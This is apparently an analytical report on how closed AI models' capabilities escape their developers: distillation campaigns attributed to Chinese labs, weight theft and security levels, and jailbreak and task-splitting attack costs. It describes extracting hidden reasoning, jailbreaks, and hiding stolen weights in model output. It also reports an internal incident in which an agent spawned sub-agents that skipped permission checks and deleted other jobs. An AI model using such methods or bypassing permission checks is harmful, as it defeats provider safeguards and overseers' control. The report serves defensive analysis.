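Z.ai's campaign bears most directly on safeguards. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company reportedly used puzzles based on known software flaws to collect hacking skills from US models. It first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the classifiers interfered too much. It then switched to another US company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

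This suggests that external safeguards can protect a specific dangerous ability from distillation if the copier has to ask for it fairly openly. The chemistry experiment shows how a copier might learn from less obvious questions. But Z.ai didn't need such questions to copy hacking abilities, because a less protected model was available. One provider's safeguards gave limited protection as long as another provider offered similar abilities with weaker safeguards.

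### The US government's accusations and China's reply

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. He accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from US models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

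On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

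Their strongest claim is that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired through distillation.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after that period. Every Claude model on the list is also newer than the original R1, so Claude outputs could only have gone into later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

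The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign, published the same month, mentions only Opus. The agencies may have had other evidence. These problems don't refute the general accusation, but they are reasons not to treat every entry in the advisory as established.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US companies share information and look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training. An honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspected could then get worse answers without knowing why.

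### How much the laboratories gained

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and its February post used the campaigns to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. The US government regards Chinese AI as a security threat. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that such beliefs were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

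Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because the providers hold the traffic records. The government advisory is only partly independent confirmation, since the agencies probably relied on company records for some of it. Still, the accusations are specific, and Google and OpenAI have made similar ones. It would be surprising if all of them were wrong that large campaigns took place.

The companies' motives matter more to whether distillation is called "illicit" than to whether the term "distillation" applies. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Fortune (2026), reporting on the February accusations, noted that the line between improper distillation and standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic draws the line at covert, large-scale copying without permission. A student model learns the same things with or without permission, but a company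 that distils its own model can put the copy behind the same filters as the original.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the laboratories learned. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, but Z.ai used most of them to clean up data it had already collected. About 770,000 passed through the system for cleaning Claude's reasoning. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, which may have sped up its research without transferring any of Claude's abilities to Qwen. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges in the February report, which by itself is weak evidence that it depended on Claude.

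Even a small number of exchanges can improve a model substantially. In the chemistry experiment, 5,000 answers closed more than a third of the gap, though only in one narrow subject. Anthropic reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use. Large gains for Qwen or Kimi are therefore plausible, but measuring them would require training the same model with and without the collected exchanges, which only the laboratories could do.

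Anthropic also says that distilling general reasoning can give a model dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This seems to conflict with the chemistry experiment, where the gain fell quickly as the training questions moved away from the dangerous subject. Both could be true, because Kaunismaa and colleagues used a few thousand answers, whereas the laboratories collected millions of exchanges, often with the reasoning included. A student model might learn general problem-solving from that much material and apply it to a subject that its earlier training had partly covered. If so, filters for particular subjects would do little to stop large laboratories, even if they worked against individuals.

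### Whether the copies lack safeguards

In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. By September, it stated without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. This is clearly true of its classifiers and account checks, but researchers have to test whether distillation makes a copy refuse fewer harmful requests.

The tests of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, all from accused laboratories, found weak safeguards. But all three models had some trained refusals, so their developers had either added or kept them.

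None of these tests shows that distillation made the safeguards weak. The developers might have put little effort into safety training for other reasons, such as cost or a lack of legal pressure. Meta's Llama models, which are not part of the accusations, also lost their refusals easily in TamperBench. A better test would be to distil a closed model into two copies of the same open-weight model, one with the closed model's refusals in the training data and one without, and compare how often each copy refuses harmful requests.

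The answer makes little practical difference if the developer publishes the copy's weights, because anyone can then remove whatever refusals it has. It matters more if a laboratory keeps the copy closed. The laboratory could then run filters as strict as Anthropic's, or none at all, regardless of what the model had learned from Claude.

The GLM-5.3 case shows how the two routes can combine. If Anthropic's account is right, Z.ai took some of the model's hacking ability from US models whose weights stayed closed, then published GLM-5.3's weights. Other people removed the refusals and shared the modified versions. They did not need fake accounts or a training budget like Z.ai's, and no US provider could see what they did with the model.

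### New defences and resold conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the reasoning data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reported the company's figure as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

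One defence protects Claude's full reasoning trace, which the API normally hides. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to reveal it by changing earlier parts of a conversation, so new API accounts can no longer make such changes on several recent models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the restriction covers all API accounts, according to Anthropic's support page. Where it covers only new accounts, distillers can get round it by using older ones, including any that a reseller has bought or stolen.

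A second defence uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that sufficiently accurate classifiers block. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

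Because of these measures, some developers have to rewrite software that edited past conversations for legitimate reasons, and a few honest customers pay for requests that Anthropic wrongly blocked. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who together would have paid for trillions of tokens. A provider that doesn't turn distillers away keeps that revenue, at least until a competitor releases the distilled model.

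The 90% to 99% figure is based only on the extraction Anthropic recognises, so it would overstate the defences' success if a distiller found an undetected method. It also doesn't measure how much less capable the copies are. In Anthropic's test, replacing the full reasoning with summaries lowered the student's programming score by less than nine points. Distillers who get no reasoning can still train on Claude's answers, its code and the steps it takes when it uses software.

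Laboratories can also buy conversations with Claude from resale services, which often save them without their customers' knowledge. SenseTime bought such conversations, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up a resale service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The requests come from people doing real work, so they lack the repetition that usually reveals a distiller. Anthropic can ban a reseller it identifies, but it cannot recall conversations that a laboratory has already bought.

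Protecting the reasoning makes newly saved conversations less valuable, and this is probably the defences' main effect on the trade. It doesn't affect older conversations, and distillers can also move to less protected models, as Z.ai reportedly did. 许 notes that Anthropic published its methods partly to persuade other developers and resellers to adopt similar ones, since its own efforts could otherwise fail.

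Restricting who can send prompts seems to work better than making the answers less useful. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic might have missed some, but thousands of fake accounts would be hard to hide in a small group of known customers. A company that sells its model to the public cannot restrict access this way.

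## Weight theft: security assessments and incident reports

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, which distillation copies only in part, without the provider's external safeguards. The weights still include the trained refusals, but the thief can remove them as easily as from a downloaded open-weight model.

The loss is also permanent, because nobody can recall a stolen file. If the thief published it, the closed model would in effect become an open-weight one. Its developer might never have run the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. A single theft could therefore do great harm, even if thefts are very rare.

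A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) lists two other requirements in its study of weight security: computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. At the time, running a leading model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it takes up far less space and many more employees need to know it. A thief might also work it out from the weights.

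### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include guessing passwords, exploiting outdated software, bribing employees and breaking into a building with weapons. The list also includes distillation, which imitates the weights without taking them. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five grades of attacker, and the researchers defined a security level (SL) for each grade.

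| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by organised criminals and insiders | Leading criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
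| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, when they concentrate on one target |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into an attack. The most capable countries can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. They rarely carry out the kind SL5 is meant to stop, which requires dedicated teams and research tailored to one organisation.

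A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication. At SL2, it keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them and logs every sensitive use. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, few employees have access to the weights, and those who do must use software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the company isolates the storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave it.

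RAND's security levels are rough benchmarks. RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and warns that experts can disagree over whether a real system meets a level. The people it interviewed also agreed much more about what criminals and amateurs can do than about what states can do, so the boundary between SL4 and SL5 is less certain than the lower ones.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

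On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). At that level a company can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop a government's best hackers. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3.

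Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can't see who is allowed to open the file that holds the weights, or whether copying it sets off an alarm. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But the objection mainly concerns whether Anthropic has reached SL3, and the company itself concedes that it could not stop the most capable states.

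Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes that concession. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The company treats two other threats as out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop them.

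Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders also lends some support to Rosen's stricter judgement, because RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. How much support depends on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated". Its protections might be meant to stop a disgruntled engineer acting alone but not one recruited and trained by a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic lists ten protections for its weights, including limits on how much data can leave its systems, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run. The public version of the report blacks out the caveats on six of the ten without identifying the six. Keeping weaknesses secret is sensible, but it gives outsiders little way to tell whether the company or its critics are right about SL3.

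The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, consisting mostly of the newspaper's unnamed sources and Rosen's statement. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. None of these accounts suggests that either company is close to SL4.

Reaching SL4 would require changes to how the companies operate, as well as more security spending. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. They also conflict with the companies' business, because a model that millions of customers use has to be online all the time, often in several cloud companies' data centres,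 and each one needs a copy of the weights.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as model providers check customers more strictly and make distillation less productive. The new defences against distillation may therefore push the best-funded attackers towards theft, which would give them a better model than distillation could.

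### Size as a defence

A thief has to get the file out of the building or across a network. Leading models take up terabytes, and such a large transfer may attract attention. A simple formula gives the time it takes:

*Transfer time* = model size ÷ outgoing bandwidth that the attacker can use unnoticed

A thief using the full capacity of an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. A security team would probably notice that much data leaving a server that normally sends short text answers, so a careful thief would have to hide the transfer in normal traffic, which limits the speed. The table gives the transfer time for three model sizes. The smallest is the size of gpt-oss-120b, which is an open model but gives an idea of how compact a capable model can be.

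| Data the attacker can send unnoticed | 65-gigabyte model | 1-terabyte model | 5-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 1.6 hours | 1 day | 5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a day | 1.3 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| 5 gigabytes a day | 13 days | 200 days | 2.7 years |

The developer can't do much about the size of its model, but it can reduce the bandwidth available to a thief. The limit has to cover all its servers combined, because an attacker who controlled 10,000 of them could steal a one-terabyte model by sending only 100 megabytes from each.

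A cap on outgoing traffic must leave room for the answers customers need, and a large provider sends out hundreds of gigabytes of them a day. A thief who controlled the servers that run the model could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for instance by slightly changing the wording. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to detect this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

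Their method relies on how a language model generates text. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible choice, and the software uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a generator with a known starting value, or seed. A second computer running the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce almost exactly the same tokens. Tiny rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token.

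In the proposed system, a separate and better-protected server repeats the calculation to check the answers. A compromised server that hides data in its answers has to choose some tokens to suit the hidden message, and the checking server can flag those that an uncompromised server would have been very unlikely to choose. The thief can still hide data where rounding differences could plausibly explain the choice, but there are few such places. Checking a finished answer is faster than generating it, because the checking server can process all the tokens at once.

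Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which is close to the two hundred days the theft would take. By the time the last piece arrived, the thief could perhaps download an open-weight model that was nearly as good. The security team would also have had more than six months to discover the intrusion by other means. The delay would be less useful if the stolen model had some ability that open-weight models were slow to match.

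Compression weakens this defence, because a thief who first shrank the file to a quarter of its size would need 50 days to send it instead of 200.

The result also depends on how many false alarms a provider can tolerate. The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below one in a hundred, but its list of contributions gives one in ten thousand. If a provider handles millions of answers a day, the lower rate could be workable, while a rate near one in a hundred could lead staff to ignore the alarm. The tested models were also much smaller than leading closed ones. In addition, the checking server has to be harder to break into than the servers it checks.

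The method's most important limitation is that it covers only one route for stealing the weights. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may instead steal a backup or get into the systems where researchers develop the model. An employee could also copy the weights to a storage device without sending anything over the network. The calculation is therefore a good guide to how long a remote theft takes when every other route is closed, which is roughly the purpose of the isolation required at SL4.

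### What intruders have reached

Known security incidents at AI developers differ greatly in how close the intruders came to the weights. Two break-ins at OpenAI apparently did not reach them. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In September 2026 outsiders used Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Companies run these programmes to find flaws before criminals do, so the second break-in was closer to a test than an attack.

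Breaking into a company's office systems does not by itself give an attacker the weights, which a well-run company keeps on separate servers. But internal messages may reveal who has access to the weights, and the attacker can then try to impersonate or bribe those people.

In another case, outsiders used a restricted model without taking its weights or any customer data. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

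The contractors temporarily had access to a leading closed model without one of its main external safeguards, and they did not need to fine-tune, distil or steal it. But Anthropic could end their access as soon as it found out. If they had copied the weights, the 90-minute response would have achieved very little.

The missing classifiers were part of a larger failure, in which all traffic from the outside workers who rate Claude's answers ran without classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. External safeguards work only while the provider runs them, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice that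 these were off.

The publicly known losses of model weights are leaks. RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. As far as is known, neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before someone posted it online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The image model Stable Diffusion also leaked before its planned release. In all three cases the developer had already shared the weights or intended to, so none tested the defences around a tightly held model.

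As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. There still appears to be none as of early December 2026. Anthropic reported that the contractors who used Mythos Preview took no weights, and the news reports on the RAND assessments include warnings of theft but no specific case.

According to War on the Rocks (2025), an online defence magazine, the consultancy Gladstone AI judged in an April 2025 report that Chinese intelligence services probably already had access to the leading laboratories' model weights and architectures. Gladstone apparently had unusually good inside access. It inferred this from the weak security it found at the laboratories and the strength of China's spies, and did not identify a particular stolen model.

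### How much the lack of confirmed thefts proves

When someone steals weights by copying them, the originals stay on the server, so the developer finds out only if it notices the copying or if the copy turns up somewhere. An internal accident at Anthropic illustrates the problem. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' actions, and Anthropic found out because of the deletions. A thief who only copied files would have caused no such damage.

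States are especially good at staying hidden. RAND notes that most of the groups behind sophisticated, long-term intrusions go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public. Victims can also keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a 2023 break-in that became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024, over a year after the company had told its own staff.

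Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at a leading laboratory who was nevertheless reportedly unconcerned about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the laboratory's work. Harris and his colleague Jeremie Harris were baffled that anyone would expect spies to show off what they had stolen.

How much the silence proves depends on who the thief would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a leading model. Criminals would probably try to sell or publish it, so suppose that a theft by criminals would have become known 90% of the time. After hearing of no such theft, the observer should lower the estimate to about 2%:

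(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

If the thief would be a state and only 10% of its thefts became known, the same lack of confirmed cases would lower the estimated probability of a theft from 20% to just 18%. The lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that nobody has stolen and published a leading closed model, but it is almost no evidence about whether an intelligence service has one.

If Anthropic's figures are right, Alibaba, Moonshot and others used tens of thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers. They would have had less reason to do this if they had the weights of the same models, so these distillation campaigns are some evidence that the companies had not received stolen copies, at least not of the latest versions. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them for its own use, since sharing them with a company would make discovery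 more likely.

States can get into well-defended networks. On the same day as the Financial Times story, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used Artex, an AI-powered tool that can automate attacks on many organisations at once, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If the suspicion is correct, companies at SL3 probably could not keep the same attackers out.

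### Who can use this route

Stealing weights may cost a state less than analysts estimate, because they often base their estimates on what the parts of an attack would cost to buy, such as $500,000 for an unknown flaw in a web browser. RAND points out that governments develop such tools in advance and use them many times, so one more attack adds little cost. States also have the computing power to run a model that takes up terabytes, and the staff to remove its refusals.

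Criminal groups have a harder time stealing weights. A company at SL3 should usually be able to keep them out, and a company slightly below it would still be a difficult target. Their best chance is probably an insider who is bribed, threatened or angry. Insiders don't have to break through the outer defences, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they are a significant risk. But an insider who is caught faces prosecution, and whoever hires one has to trust a stranger to keep the plan secret.

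Someone who just wants a model that doesn't refuse has no reason to steal one while thousands of altered open-weight models can be downloaded. Most people would benefit from a theft only if the thief published the weights. A spy agency has good reasons not to publish them, because that would reveal the theft and give the model to its rivals. A disgruntled employee or political activist might publish them for those very effects, and RAND's SL3 is the first security level meant to stop such people.

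## Attack costs compared across access regimes

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime has several ways to get one that won't refuse, and will probably choose whichever works for the least money and effort. How much closed weights protect against misuse therefore depends on how the methods compare on both. Published success rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't reliably show which method is easiest.

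### Why success rates from different studies don't line up

In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 97% of the AdvBench requests after abliteration, counting every request that at least one of 96 edited versions answered. In experiments by Murphy and colleagues, GPT-4o received an average StrongREJECT grade above 0.80 after jailbreak-tuning. These results do not show that the open model was easier to break, because the two groups measured success differently and asked the models different questions.

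Hossain and colleagues reviewed the inventors' own evaluations of four well-known defences and found that none of three standard safety tests appeared in more than one evaluation. The choice of test can change the result. When tampering raised a model's score on StrongREJECT, its scores on three other tests tended to rise too, but the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.71.

The test questions can also be too easy. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, a popular set of harmful requests. Most models, including weak ones, scored above 80%. If a weak open model can already answer a question, a closed model's answer gives an attacker nothing extra. Other test questions are too innocuous to trigger refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than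 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset, so the dataset could not measure how well their safeguards worked.

Attack costs are also hard to compare across model generations. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 removing GPT-3.5's refusals in 2023, before providers did much screening, and that price shows little about a model released in 2026. The limit on how much an attack may damage a model's abilities also differs between studies. When Hossain and colleagues let models lose a fifth of their exam accuracy instead of a tenth, harmfulness scores rose, sharply for two small Qwen models.

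A fair comparison of two routes would hold at least these things constant:

- the harmful tasks, which should be hard enough that a weak model fails them and harmful enough that a guarded model refuses them
- the grader, which should check whether answers are correct as well as whether the model gave them
- the models' ability before the attack, and roughly when they came out
- the amount of ability that the attack may destroy
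- the attacker's skill, hours, number of attempts and budget, including the cost of accounts and hardware
- the period of use, so that bans and repairs count against the attacker

None of the experiments on fine-tuning, abliteration or distillation meets all of these conditions. Murphy and colleagues came fairly close by using one family of attacks and one grader for three closed models and one open model, but they had to vary the training data to suit each provider's screening. There is no clean way to avoid this, because screening is part of what a closed model is supposed to offer.

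### Closed models that outsiders can only prompt

Most outsiders can only send prompts to the leading closed models, so the most important comparison is between a downloaded model and a guarded service. The best evidence on guarded services comes from AISI, whose testers cooperate with developers, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. They record how long an expert needs to find one, which is more useful than a success rate because it measures the effort an attack takes.

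AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse and measured how often the model complied, so they don't show whether a beginner could have used the answers. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

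Seven hours to find a jailbreak is still less than a working day, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a successful jailbreak, unlike some kinds of tampering, reduces the model's capabilities only slightly.

The strongest protection covers only some subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking a single model took about 5 hours for requests within a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI says such differences arise because developers build some monitoring systems to catch only one category of request, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying honest customers. Anthropic has since added cybersecurity and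 chemistry classifiers to Claude Fable 5, but AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so its timings don't measure how much work those classifiers add for attackers.

In its tests, AISI broke the safeguards on open-weight models much faster than those on well-defended closed models, but it broke those on some closed models about as quickly as on the open ones. By this measure, a company that hosts its model but puts little effort into safeguards protects the public about as much as one that publishes the weights. More capable models were not reliably safer. Using results from a public competition, AISI found that differences in scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences.

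With some open-weight models, an attacker doesn't have to remove any safeguards. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The time to a first successful jailbreak doesn't capture the cost of keeping access, because a provider can fix each jailbreak it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert costs $150 an hour and each new jailbreak takes 7 hours, or $1,050. If the provider finds and blocks each one after two months, six months of access costs $3,150. If it does so after a week, the attacker has to pay 26 times, for a total of $27,300. Later jailbreaks might cost less, because the expert learns from earlier ones, or more, because the easy weaknesses are used up first. With a downloaded model, the attacker pays once.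 A provider can therefore make repeated jailbreaks quite expensive if it detects and blocks them quickly.

### Combining an open model with a closed one

An attacker can also use an open and a closed model together. Brown and colleagues built a benchmark in June 2025 to measure what attackers gain from doing so.

In the scenario Brown and colleagues describe, the attacker has a weak open-weight model that never refuses and access to a strong closed model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks a harmful task into smaller questions that look innocent, the strong model answers them, and the weak model assembles the result. Criminals already work in a similar way. They cite a case in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities made ordinary requests to a model, for cover letters and answers to interview questions.

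They define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks that the attack completes, minus the share that the weak model completes alone:

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*)

This is the same idea as marginal risk, with the weak open model as the baseline. To measure it, the researchers needed questions that weak models got wrong, that guarded models refused, and that an unguarded strong model could answer. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates based on an existing set of multiple-choice questions. After filtering, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained. The table gives the percentage of the biology questions that each closed model helped to answer correctly. The last column uses a version of the combined attack in which the researchers trained the weak model to write better sub-questions.

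| Closed model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Combined with a weak open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The combination made the greatest difference with GPT-5, the model most resistant to jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the smaller ones. The combination gave attackers no advantage against models that were easy to jailbreak. Better refusals therefore seem to push attackers towards splitting up their requests, a tactic against which refusals are less effective.

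The low scores in the first column need careful interpretation, because a model that refuses a multiple-choice question scores worse than one that guesses. If the questions had four options, guessing would give 25%, and the uplift from GPT-5 over guessing would be about 26 points, much less than the 49 points between the first and last columns. Choosing a correct option is also far easier than carrying out a biological experiment.

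A more serious limitation is how the researchers decided which answers were correct. They kept a question only if GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all gave the same answer, and treated that answer as right. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 are open-weight models, so an attacker who could run either of them could have answered these questions without a closed model. The benchmark shows that a weak open model becomes more dangerous with a closed one to consult, but it can't show that the best open models do. Testing that would require questions that the best open models of the day get wrong.

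In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment, training on a closed model's answers helped models with up to 72 billion parameters, which suggests that stronger open models would benefit too, at least from this kind of training. In both studies, the attacker could gain from a closed model without getting it to answer an openly harmful request.

Analysts therefore can't assess the two regimes separately and add up the results. An open-weight release gives attackers whatever the model can do alone, plus whatever it can do with help from closed services. A provider judging whether its filters are adequate has to consider which open models its customers might also be running. The budget formula can account for this if it treats each combination of open models and closed services as a separate route with its own cost and ability, but an analyst who lists only downloads and jailbreaks will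 underestimate what an attacker can do.

Closed weights give defenders one advantage here, because a provider can monitor requests to its own model, while nobody can monitor the open model's half of the work. The smaller questions look harmless individually, so a filter that judges one prompt at a time will miss most of them, but a provider can examine many requests from the same account together. Brown and colleagues found such monitoring promising, though they acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts. Anthropic gave a similar reason for keeping 30 days of Fable 5 traffic.

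### What waiting costs

An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Estimates of the lag between the two range from about two months to about seven.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much shorter lag on an index of general ability. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 93 days earlier.

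Most of the difference in lag probably comes from the subject tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, gives an average lag of four months since January 2026 on the group's own general index, but about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag also varies within cybersecurity. AISI found in July that, on short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

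Lee and Barry's analysis could not have included Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot published the model's weights almost three weeks later, on November 4. If it is also good at hacking, the lag in cybersecurity may already be shorter than six months.

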